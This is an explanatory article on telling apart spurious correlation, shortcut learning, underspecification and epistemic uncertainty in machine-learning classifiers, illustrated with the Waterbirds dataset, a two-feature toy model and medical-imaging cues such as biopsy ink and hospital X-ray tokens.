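# Underspecification, Shortcut Learning, Spurious Correlation and Epistemic Uncertainty: How to Tell Them Apart

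## Four claims about a model that can fail on new data

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on examples they kept out of training, but a classifier that does well on those can still fail on the inputs people later give it. Researchers explain such failures with four terms that often appear together, sometimes as synonyms, but describe different things. Spurious correlation describes a dataset, shortcut learning describes a trained model, underspecification describes a procedure for producing models, and epistemic uncertainty describes somebody's lack of knowledge.

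The Waterbirds dataset is a standard example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds from land birds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the land birds have land. Suppose a classifier trained on these images labels a picture of a sparrow in front of a lake "waterbird". People might make any of four claims about this mistake.

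- The dataset claim: in the training images, water goes with waterbirds. This would be true even if nobody had ever trained a model on them.
- The model claim: this particular classifier uses the background to choose its label.
- The pipeline claim: the same training procedure could equally well have returned a classifier that ignores the background.
- The knowledge claim: nobody knows which label is right for a picture like this. Here the subject is what people, or a system, know about the answer.

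The dataset claim is true of Waterbirds by construction. The knowledge claim is false, because Sagawa and colleagues labelled every image by species, so a sparrow is a land bird regardless of the background. Testing the model claim and the pipeline claim requires experiments.

### Training, held-out testing and distribution shift

Training starts from a set of inputs x with labels y and a family of possible models. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number, higher for a worse prediction, and the training algorithm adjusts the model f until its average loss over the N training examples,

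(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

is small. Nothing in this quantity refers to how the model arrives at its answers. In Waterbirds the bird itself is the core feature, the property of the input that the task intends the model to use. The background is a cue: it goes with the label in the training data, but the task does not intend the model to use it. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background both earn a low loss on every image where the two agree.

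To check that a model has not merely memorised its examples, developers set some data aside at random before training and measure accuracy on them afterwards. These held-out data come from the same source as the training data, the training distribution, so the score predicts performance on more data of the same kind. It is a weak test of whether the model relies on the background. *Mind the GAP*, a 2024 paper on the same problem, lists 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water among the 4,795 training images. The other 240 (184 land birds on water and 56 waterbirds on land) are conflict examples, images on which the core feature and the cue point to different labels. A rule that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of images from this distribution.

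Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, weighting each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was 60.0%.

Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution, which covers the inputs and labels that occur when the model is in use. If half the birds of each kind in deployment stood in front of the mismatched background, the background rule's accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, even though the model had not changed.

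### The four notions

A spurious correlation is an association in the data between the label and a cue that is irrelevant to the task, so the same association can be spurious for one task and not for another. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious. The association doesn't have to be an accident of data collection, since waterbirds really do live near water. Rival formal definitions exist, and some require the link to be non-causal.

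A shortcut is a trained model's reliance on a cue to make predictions. A spurious correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible but not certain. The experiments in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) used datasets with five planted spurious correlations, and the trained models learned four of them as shortcuts. A model can also rely on a cue only partly, combining it with the core feature. Reliance on a cue does no visible harm as long as the cue remains correlated with the label.

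An underspecified pipeline is a training pipeline that could return many models with equal held-out performance but different behaviour on other inputs. The pipeline covers everything used to produce a model, including the architecture, data, optimizer, settings and the rule for selecting the final version. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that such pipelines are everywhere in modern practice. The resulting models can differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as initial weights and data order. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe fifty image classifiers that differed only in this way. Their accuracy was practically the same on ordinary test images but varied by orders of magnitude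 more on some sets of corrupted images.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right prediction that more knowledge could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the inputs do not determine the label. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Epistemic uncertainty depends on what a person or system knows, so a claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies whose uncertainty it is. For example, someone who knows that the labels in Waterbirds indicate the type of bird can label a sparrow on a lake, but someone who had seen only sparrows in forests and gulls at sea, each with an unexplained label 0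 or 1, would not know which label to give.

### Overlapping vocabulary

Few publications distinguish these four notions. Steinmann and colleagues found that researchers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" for the same underlying problem, and that separate lines of work have developed under each name. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause. For example, a bird's build and abilities influence both where it lives and which class it belongs to, and so produce the association between background and label. Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving "confounder" for that meaning. Their own definitions clear up much of the confusion by placing spurious correlations in the data and shortcuts in the model's decisions.

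Other papers use these terms differently. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcut learning, group robustness and simplicity bias (the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first) among the names for spurious correlations, and applies "underspecified" to datasets. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that worked with a causal definition of "spurious", the standard one in statistics. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature and proposes one. The definition is very broad. The paper proves that if a core feature exists, any model that gets some but not all answers right has a shortcut feature relative to it, so reporting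 a shortcut in this sense tells readers little more than that the model makes mistakes.

Shortcuts and underspecification are harder to separate, because the two founding papers describe partly the same thing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a set of pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. At least three features are enough to tell them apart: shape, number of white pixels and location. Test images from the same source cannot show which one a model uses. A simple fully connected network trained on the pictures used location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the experimenters moved the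 shapes.

In the vocabulary above, the network's use of location is a shortcut. Having three equally good rules is close to what D'Amour and colleagues mean by underspecification, but their term applies to what a pipeline would return. If this network learned the location rule on every run, the pipeline would settle the choice of rule even though the data leave it open. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not take this particular shortcut, because its architecture treats all parts of an image alike. *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, comes closer to the pipeline claim in stating that data, architecture, optimizer and objective together often leave many solutions open. D'Amour and colleagues cite the shortcut paper with approval and add that pipelines identical except for the random seed can produce models with different shortcuts.

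"Underspecified" can also describe prompts that leave out essential requirements, as in Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), *What Prompts Don't Say*. This separate sense concerns the instructions given to a language model, not its training.

### Different evidence, different repairs

The choice between the four claims decides what an investigator should measure and what an engineer should change.

Counting examples is enough to settle the dataset claim, without a model. The fix is to change the data, for instance by collecting more images of land birds on water. A few images can make a large difference. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), ordinary training on the full dataset gave 74.9% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Accuracy on this measure was 33.4% without the conflict examples, which made up one in twenty training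 images.

Establishing the model claim requires an experiment on the model; counting training examples is not enough. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports such an experiment on 1,000 Waterbirds test images. The experimenters kept a trained model's weights fixed and gave it images with either the background or the foreground filled in. The table shows the resulting accuracies beside the training counts from *Mind the GAP*.

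| Group | Training images | Normal input | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 97.6% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 70.5% | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 77.0% | 84.1% | 34.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 98.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |

When shown only the background, the model labelled about 70% of the land birds on water as waterbirds. Removing the background raised its accuracy on both kinds of conflict example and lowered it on the matched images, so this model uses both the bird and the background. The foreground masks came from the model's own processing and may not follow the bird's outline exactly, so the split between the two columns is somewhat rough.

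A problem described by the model claim can be fixed without changing the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. With a strong penalty on large weights in both cases, ordinary training gave 95.7% average accuracy and 21.3% on the worst group; group DRO gave 96.6% and 84.6%. Both methods used the same images, so the spurious correlation in the data was equally strong. However, group DRO needs conflict examples to learn from. In the background-swapping experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy to 82.2% on the full dataset, but when the conflict examples were missing, its worst-group accuracy was only 27.6%, lower than with ordinary training.

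The two models that were nearly equal on average and 63 points apart on the worst group were trained with different objectives, so they came from different pipelines. They show that average accuracy cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one, but they don't prove the pipeline claim, because they don't show whether either pipeline would produce both kinds. Testing that requires running one pipeline repeatedly and putting the resulting models through a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure. The background-swapping results hint that one pipeline can produce both. The reported spread for ordinary training was 3.3 points on the worst group and 0.4 points on the average, though the worst group's smaller number of test images would produce some of that difference.

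If the pipeline claim holds, the engineer can add the missing requirement to the pipeline, for example by using the stress test to select among trained models. This remedy fails under structural conflict, where the best predictor on the training distribution has to use the cue. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions doctors had judged cancerous. The ink carried real information about the label, perhaps because the doctors knew things that the image did not show. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on held-out data, and retraining with another seed would not have helped.

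To follow up the knowledge claim, an investigator looks for an answer that someone may already have. For Waterbirds there is little to find, but some of the original labels were wrong, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version of the dataset with corrected labels. When the answer is missing, the obvious remedy is more data, and the source of the data then matters more than the amount. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all training examples come from one region of inputs and the question concerns another, where a single hidden fact fixes the label. One labelled example from the second region removes the uncertainty, while any number of further examples from the first leaves it unchanged.

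Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble (several models trained for the same task whose predictions are compared) can shrink to zero while the uncertainty stays the same. So if ten retrained bird classifiers all label the sparrow "waterbird", their agreement is evidence about the pipeline that produced them but a very poor guide to what the bird is.

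## A two-feature example in which the four claims separate

It is hard to settle all four claims on real images because nobody can list every property of a photograph. In a toy version of Waterbirds with two features, we can settle them by arithmetic. The label Y is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a land bird, and the two classes are equally common. The core feature C stands for the bird's appearance and the cue S for the background. Each is 1 if it points to a waterbird and 0 for a land bird. C matches Y with probability a, and S matches Y with probability b. C and S are independent given Y, so within either class, a misleading background is no more likely when C is wrong than when C is right.

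In deployment, S is equally likely to take either value regardless of the bird, while C keeps its accuracy. The Waterbirds test set has the same design. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that each class in it is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

A classifier here is a rule that assigns a label to each of the four possible inputs (C, S), so there are sixteen classifiers. Only four of them give the label that both features indicate whenever the features agree, and with the values of a and b used below, the other twelve always do worse in training. The four differ only on conflict examples. Rule C uses only the bird, and rule S uses only the background. "C-and-S" answers "waterbird" only if both features indicate it, and "C-or-S" does so if at least one does. Their accuracies, in per cent, are as follows.

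| Rule | Case 1: training | Case 1: deployment | Case 2: training | Case 2: deployment | Case 3: training | Case 3: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| S | 100 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| C-and-S | 100 | 75 | 92.5 | 70 | 97.5 | 75 |
| C-or-S | 100 | 75 | 92.5 | 70 | 97.5 | 75 |

The dataset claim depends only on b. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if the label's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability. Here the probability of a waterbird given S = 1 is b, compared with 0.5 overall, so S qualifies unless b is 0.5. C also qualifies, because the test doesn't distinguish a cue from a core feature. Making that distinction requires knowing the task.

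### Case 1: the cue and the core feature are both perfect

Let a = b = 1. Only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) occur in training, so all four rules are always right on both training and held-out data. In deployment, the four inputs are equally common and the right label is always C. Rule S is wrong on (0,1), a land bird on water, and (1,0), a waterbird on land, so its accuracy is 50%. C-and-S is wrong only on (1,0), and C-or-S is wrong only on (0,1), so each has an accuracy of 75%.

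The dataset claim is true here. The model claim is false if training happened to return rule C and true if it returned any of the other three rules.

D'Amour and colleagues trace underspecified failures to situations like this one, in which the training distribution gives no probability to the inputs that would tell the rules apart. But the tie between the four rules doesn't establish the pipeline claim, because a pipeline may break the tie the same way on every run, as with the stars and moons. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several features each gave the label perfectly. One set used simple shapes, with colour, shape, scale and orientation as the features. They trained three types of network from ten random initializations each, then tested them on images where the features disagreed. Colour was by far the strongest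 influence in all three types. Two of them followed it almost completely, scoring near 100% when answers were graded by colour and about 33%, chance level for three classes, when graded by any other feature. The third also picked up some of the other features. The ranking of the features barely changed between initializations.

The knowledge claim concerns a person who has only the training data and doesn't know what the task is. Suppose this person considers the four rules equally likely and sees the input (1,0). C and C-or-S give the label 1, while S and C-and-S give 0, so the person has 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, the same as for a fair coin toss. All of it is epistemic, because each rule fixes the label completely and the person is unsure only about which rule is right. The figure depends on the starting beliefs, so someone who put 70% on C and 10% on each of the others would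 have 0.72 bits.

An ensemble whose members had all learned rule S would all predict the label 0, so a measure based on their disagreement would be 0 bits. Conversely, an engineer who knows the task has no uncertainty about (1,0), even if the pipeline returns a different rule with every seed.

More (0,0) or (1,1) examples change nothing, since all four rules predict them equally well. A single labelled example of a waterbird on land rules out S and C-and-S and removes the uncertainty about (1,0). C and C-or-S remain, and they disagree about (0,1), where the uncertainty is still a full bit. Singling out C takes one labelled example each of (1,0) and (0,1), or one sentence saying that the task is to classify the bird. Young calls this kind of uncertainty "mechanism-reducible", meaning that only a change in where the data come from can reduce it.

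Waterbirds without its conflict examples is a real dataset of this type. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that ordinary training gave 93.6% test accuracy on the full dataset, but 68.4% when the conflict examples were removed from the training data. Relying only on the background would have given 50%, so those networks had learned something about the birds too. The paper's own method reached 95.1% without any conflict examples in the training data. Its extra information came from 287 images marked to show which patches contained the bird. A second network learned from these to separate birds from backgrounds, and the method then pasted birds onto other backgrounds, which in effect created the missing examples.

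### Case 2: the cue is the better predictor

Now let a = 0.90 and b = 0.95. Out of 1,000 training images, both features are right on 855, only S is right on 95, only C is right on 45, and both are wrong on 5. S is right on 68% of the 140 conflict examples, so the most accurate rule follows the background whenever the features disagree. That rule scores 95% in training and 50% in deployment, while rule C scores 90% in both. A developer who picks the model with the higher held-out accuracy therefore gets the one that is 40 points less accurate in deployment.

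This is structural conflict. The dataset claim is true, and the model claim is true of the best rule, S. The pipeline claim is false as long as the pipeline finds S, because the next-best rules are 2.5 points behind. In a sample of 100 images, C still has about an 11% chance of doing at least as well as S by luck. With 1,000 images that chance is negligible, so collecting more data of the same kind only makes the pipeline more likely to choose the wrong rule. Retraining would return S again, so every member of an ensemble would predict 0 for (1,0). An ensemble of S rules also predicts 0 for (1,0) when both features are perfect, but here the training data support that answer.

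The uncertainty also differs in kind from that in Case 1. On a conflict example from the training distribution, the odds are 68 to 32 even if a and b are known exactly, which gives 0.91 bits of uncertainty. All of it is aleatoric, because further examples cannot sharpen those odds. Case 1 has 1 bit, so a single figure for total uncertainty would hardly distinguish the two cases. The uncertainty is aleatoric only relative to the given inputs, however. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can separate two classes that overlap without it, and a sharper photograph of the bird might do the same here.

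A developer who doesn't know how backgrounds will behave in deployment also has epistemic uncertainty about that, and the training data contain no information about it, no matter how many images they include.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse the same two-feature model with different numbers. The core feature is right 75% of the time, and the cue is right 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other. The predictor with the lowest average squared error follows the cue when the two features conflict. When they reverse the cue so that it is right only 10% of the time, this predictor mislabels 90% of inputs and its loss rises to 0.985. A predictor that always answers "undecided" has a loss of 0.5, and one that uses only the core feature stays at 0.375. Two training sources, unlike one, make it possible to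 distinguish the cue from the core feature, because the cue's accuracy differs between the sources and the core feature's does not.

### What the independence assumption does

In Case 1, the assumption holds automatically in training because C equals Y. C is therefore constant given Y, and a constant is independent of everything. The same is true of Case 3 below. Case 2 needs the assumption because a and b alone do not determine how often the two features are wrong together.

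Under the independence assumption, the odds from the two features multiply. C = 1 favours a waterbird by 9 to 1 and S = 0 favours a land bird by 19 to 1, so on the input (1,0) the odds are 19 to 9 for a land bird, which gives the same 68%. Without independence the figure could differ, for example because fog might hide both the bird and the lake in the same photograph. If S were wrong only on images where C is wrong too, there would be 50 conflict examples in 1,000 and S would be right on all of them. If the two were never wrong together, there would be 150, and S would be right on 100, or 67%. As long as the overlap in errors is the same in both classes, S is right more often than C on conflict examples whenever b is greater than a. So the verdict in Case 2 doesn't depend on independence, though the 68% figure does.

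The assumption also makes it possible to learn about the cue without labels. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses it, together with the predictions of a classifier that sees only stable features, to work out how an unstable feature relates to the label. In the toy example, C and S agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With a known to be 0.90, this is 0.1 + 0.8b. Agreement on 86% of images gives b = 0.95, and agreement on 50% gives b = 0.5. An engineer could therefore use unlabelled deployment images to detect that the background had become uninformative. The method goes wrong if the assumption is false. For example, if S were wrong only where C is wrong, the two would agree on 95% of training images, and the formula would give b = 1.06, which is impossible.

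We assume that in deployment S is a coin toss, independent of the label and C. The scores of C-and-S and C-or-S depend on this assumption because it makes the four inputs equally common.

### Case 3: the core feature is perfect and the cue is not

Let a = 1 and b = 0.95, which are close to the values in the Waterbirds dataset. Out of 1,000 training images, 25 are waterbirds on land and 25 are land birds on water. Rule C classifies all 1,000 correctly. Rule S misclassifies 50, and the rules C-and-S and C-or-S misclassify 25 each.

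With enough ordinary data, we can now tell which rule is best. A sample of 20 has a 0.36 probability (0.95²⁰) of containing no conflict example, which would make it indistinguishable from a sample in Case 1. For a sample of 100, the probability is 0.006. Excluding all three rivals to rule C still requires both kinds of conflict example, so it takes more data. The chance of having both is 15% with 20 images, 85% with 100 and 99.9% with 300. Young shows more generally that if a fraction η of the data comes from the informative region, a sample much smaller than 1/η is almost no help. With one conflict example per thousand images on average, even a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

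*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure that separates this case from structural conflict. The measure is the "unique information" in the cue, which is zero if adding noise to the core feature can imitate the cue for the purpose of predicting the label. In Case 3, flipping C at random 5% of the time produces a feature exactly as informative as S, so the unique information is zero. In Case 2, no added noise will turn a feature that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 95% of the time, and the unique information is 0.18 bits.

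The best predictor needs the cue if the cue's unique information is positive, and may still use it if that value is zero. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the cue 75% or 80%. Adding noise to the core feature can imitate this cue, so the cue's unique information is zero, and the best predictor always chooses the label that the core feature indicates. Its confidence still depends on the cue, at 97% when the two features agree and 72% when they conflict. Reversing the cue therefore raises this predictor's squared loss from about 0.15 to 0.28, while a predictor that uses only the core feature stays at 0.18. The cue would be completely redundant only if the core feature were always right.

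Whether a real dataset has a perfect core feature can depend on how well a model or measurement method can extract that feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats Waterbirds as a task in which the bird's body determines the label. Halder and colleagues measured the same dataset and found more unique information in the background than information of any kind in the bird. However, their method first compresses each image into a coarse set of clusters, which may discard much of what identifies the bird. Similarly, for a network that could identify the bird correctly only 90% of the time, Waterbirds would be an instance of Case 2.

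A trained model may rely on the cue even when the core feature is perfect and easy to read. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a perfect core feature, a cue that was right 90% of the time and many noise features. The model fitted the training data perfectly but scored below 40% on data in which the cue was right only 10% of the time. They attribute this to ordinary training favouring wide margins between the classes. The cue's values were ten times larger, so the model could use it to get a wide margin with smaller weights. The model was right on roughly 90% of new examples where the cue pointed the right way and 30% of those where it did not, which gives an accuracy of about 84% on held-out data from the training distribution. Unlike in the first two cases, at least someone who knew that 100% was attainable could have noticed the problem from held-out accuracy.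 LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a small neural network can also learn a simple cue first and fail to learn a more complex, perfect core feature, if conflict examples are rare enough.

Other models trained on the same data make little use of the cue. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. One of their datasets consists of handwritten digits whose colour matches the label in 97.5% of training images. Networks trained at a low learning rate kept relying on colour, while those trained at a high rate relied on it early in training and then switched to the digit's shape. The researchers saw the same pattern across several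 datasets and architectures. As in the comparison of ordinary training with group DRO, the networks were trained on the same data but with different pipelines, which here differed in learning rate.

### Case 4: no cue at all

Suppose the classifier is given only a blurred silhouette, with no background, and has to estimate how often a silhouette of this shape belongs to a waterbird. In one dataset, 3 of 4 such images are waterbirds; in another, 300 of 400 are. The observed rate is 75% in both, but the estimate from 400 images is much more reliable.

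If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before seeing the data, the standard deviation of the rate afterward is about 0.18 with four images and 0.02 with 400. The rate has a 95% probability of being between 0.28 and 0.95 given the small dataset, and between 0.71 and 0.79 given the large one. With four images, there is a 19% chance that most birds with this silhouette are land birds, in which case "waterbird" is the wrong label.

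Both datasets leave about 0.81 bits of aleatoric uncertainty about the next bird, because the silhouette does not determine the species. The small dataset leaves another 0.11 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and the large one leaves another 0.002. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) makes the same comparison between a handful of coin flips and a thousand.

There is no spurious correlation here and nothing for a shortcut to use. The pipeline isn't underspecified either, since calculating a rate from the same four images gives the same answer on every run, even though that answer could easily be wrong by 20 points. The right remedy is more images of the ordinary kind, which were useless in Case 1.

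### Which claims hold in which case

The last column of the table refers to somebody who has only the training data.

| Case | Dataset claim: the cue goes with the label | Model claim: the model uses the cue | Pipeline claim: equally accurate models could behave differently | Knowledge claim: more knowledge would help to predict the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both features perfect (a = b = 1) | True | False of rule C, true of the other three | True if runs return different rules, false if all return the same one | True: 1 bit on each conflict example, which ordinary data cannot reduce |
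| 2. Cue better than core feature (a = 0.90, b = 0.95) | True | True of the best rule | False, given enough data | False for the training distribution with enough data; true for deployment |
| 3. Core feature perfect, cue imperfect (a = 1, b = 0.95) | True | True of some trained models, false of others | False among the most accurate models, since only rule C reaches 100% | False once the data include both kinds of conflict example |
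| 4. No cue | False | False | False | True, but ordinary data reduce the uncertainty |

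## Showing that a dataset contains a spurious correlation

In the two-feature example, we knew what the cue was and how often it predicted the label correctly. With real data, someone has to find the cue, measure how strongly it correlates with the label, and decide that the model should not use it for the task.

Medical imaging provides two examples. Doctors mark the planned biopsy site on a patient's skin in ink, which then appears in photographs that researchers use to train skin-cancer classifiers. Radiology technicians put a metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray to show left and right, and the token's appearance and position vary between hospitals.

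### Counting the cue against the label

Investigators have to identify a cue before they can count it, and they usually do so by looking through the images. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) looked through the 25,331 photographs in ISIC 2019, a public collection of magnified skin images, and found ink on 621, rulers on 3,445 and dark corners on 9,187. These totals are not broken down by diagnosis, so they cannot show whether any of the cues is correlated with one. Ink on 2.5% of the images would be harmless if it were equally common on cancers and moles, but it would be a nearly perfect sign of melanoma if all 621 images showed melanomas.

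For text, *UNMASK* automates the search. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any input. This makes it possible to count exactly how often each pattern occurs, but the method misses patterns such a program can't capture, such as differences in style or topic.

The next step is to tabulate the cue against the label. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) counted ink in 12,563 clinical photographs, using a separate network to find the inked pixels.

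| Diagnosis | Images with ink |
|---|---|
| Melanoma | 58% |
| Nevus (mole) | 48% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% |
| Actinic keratosis | 76% |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 58% |
| Other | 66% |

Ink appears in 58% of melanoma images and 48% of mole images, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, where 1 means no association. But 66% of all the images have ink, so for a classifier that has to choose among all seven diagnoses, ink is slight evidence against melanoma. It multiplies the probability of melanoma by 0.58/0.66, or 0.88. An investigator who compares only melanomas and moles would get the direction of the association wrong for the seven-way task.

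An odds ratio can also differ from 1 by chance, and testing many cues makes it more likely that at least one will look significant. Out of 100 cues unrelated to the label, about five will pass a significance test at the 5% level. *UNMASK* uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least as lopsided as the observed one if the cue and the label were unrelated. It then corrects for the number of cues tested and repeats the test on held-out data.

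Comparing sources gives further evidence, since an association that changes from source to source is suspect. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana, so anything that identifies the hospital is correlated with the label. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) annotated seven artifacts by hand, including ink, rulers and hair, in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a dermoscopy atlas. The artifacts had only modest correlations with malignancy, and their distribution differed noticeably between the two sources. The same comparison works across time periods, such as before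 and after a clinic replaces its cameras. An association that is stable across sources can still be spurious, as with waterbirds and water backgrounds, because waterbirds live near water everywhere.

Finally, an investigator can measure how well the cue predicts the label in a dataset by training a classifier on the cue alone. Zech and colleagues ranked X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH using only each hospital's average pneumonia rate. This gave an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, of 0.861. The AUC was this high because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH, so the hospital alone orders 73% of such pairs correctly and 2% incorrectly, and the rest are ties. Networks that read the X-rays scored only 0.750 and 0.802 when ranking patients within a single hospital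 system.

A cue-only classifier can only test properties of the cue that vary between images. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on images with everything except the ink blanked out. Its accuracy was 28%, no better than always guessing the most common diagnosis. But all the images contained ink, so the experiment tested whether the ink's shape and colour reveal the diagnosis, not whether its presence does.

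### What makes an association spurious

The token and white patches in the lung both correlate with pneumonia, so someone has to judge which correlation is legitimate. Published definitions differ in how they treat that judgement.

For *UNMASK*, any attribute that changes the label's probability qualifies. The probability of pneumonia is 34.2% given a Mount Sinai token and 10.3% in the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data, so the token qualifies, but so does the white patch. *UNMASK* applied its counts to two collections of film reviews and found ten word patterns in each, with average odds ratios of about 5. The patterns were sentiment words, which a sentiment classifier should use.

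Jiang and colleagues require the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label and to occur in more than one class. Taken literally, "non-predictive" excludes the token, which predicts pneumonia very well in these data. They probably mean that the attribute stops predicting the label when the data change, since they also describe spurious features as having correlations that tend to shift.

Steinmann and colleagues, in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, judge whether a correlation is spurious by its relevance to the task. They object to the "non-predictive" definition because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. If every Mount Sinai image showed pneumonia and no NIH image did, neither hospital's token would occur in both classes, so the definition would not cover this dataset despite its perfect correlation.

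| Feature | *UNMASK* | Jiang and colleagues | Steinmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital token | Spurious | Spurious only if "non-predictive" means unreliable in other data | Spurious |
| Hospital token that matches the label perfectly | Spurious | Not covered | Spurious |
| White patch in the lung | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |

Relevance is the best of the three standards for diagnosing a failure because it makes the judgement explicit, but it requires someone to state the task.

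Researchers often apply other standards without stating them. In a version of their study that covers 65 papers, Bell and Wang coded the papers separately, then agreed on four readings of what makes a correlation undesirable. Besides irrelevance to the task, researchers object that a correlation doesn't hold in new data, that using it does harm, or that a person would not use it. An example of the last objection is that image classifiers recognise objects by texture, whereas people go by shape.

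Bell and Wang find problems with each of these. Every correlation fails in some possible dataset, so requiring one to generalise is meaningful only if we specify the datasets in which it must hold. Human-likeness is an uncertain guide because visual perception differs between societies and many developers want systems that do better than people. Harm depends on how a developer thinks the model should represent the world. For instance, online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, and this association is stable, but a filter that uses it will censor innocent comments by and about those groups.

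The readings can also conflict. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which often appear in X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung because doctors use them to treat it. The association may well hold in many hospitals, and a radiologist who saw a tube could also infer a collapsed lung. But a classifier that relies on tubes would miss the emergency patients who have not had one inserted yet.

### Where the association comes from

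Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. A world-induced correlation exists in the population the data should represent, like the link between waterbirds and water. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how people collected the data. Their example is a photographer's signature that appears on the pictures of waterbirds but not on those of land birds.

A causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, helps to find the origin of a spurious correlation. For the X-rays, one arrow runs from the hospital to the token. Another runs from the hospital to pneumonia, because most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. No arrow connects the token and pneumonia. They are correlated because the hospital is a confounder, a common cause of both.

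The hospital also affects the label directly, not only through the disease. The software that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels recorded pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used. Some of the difference between the recorded pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore reflect labelling rather than illness.

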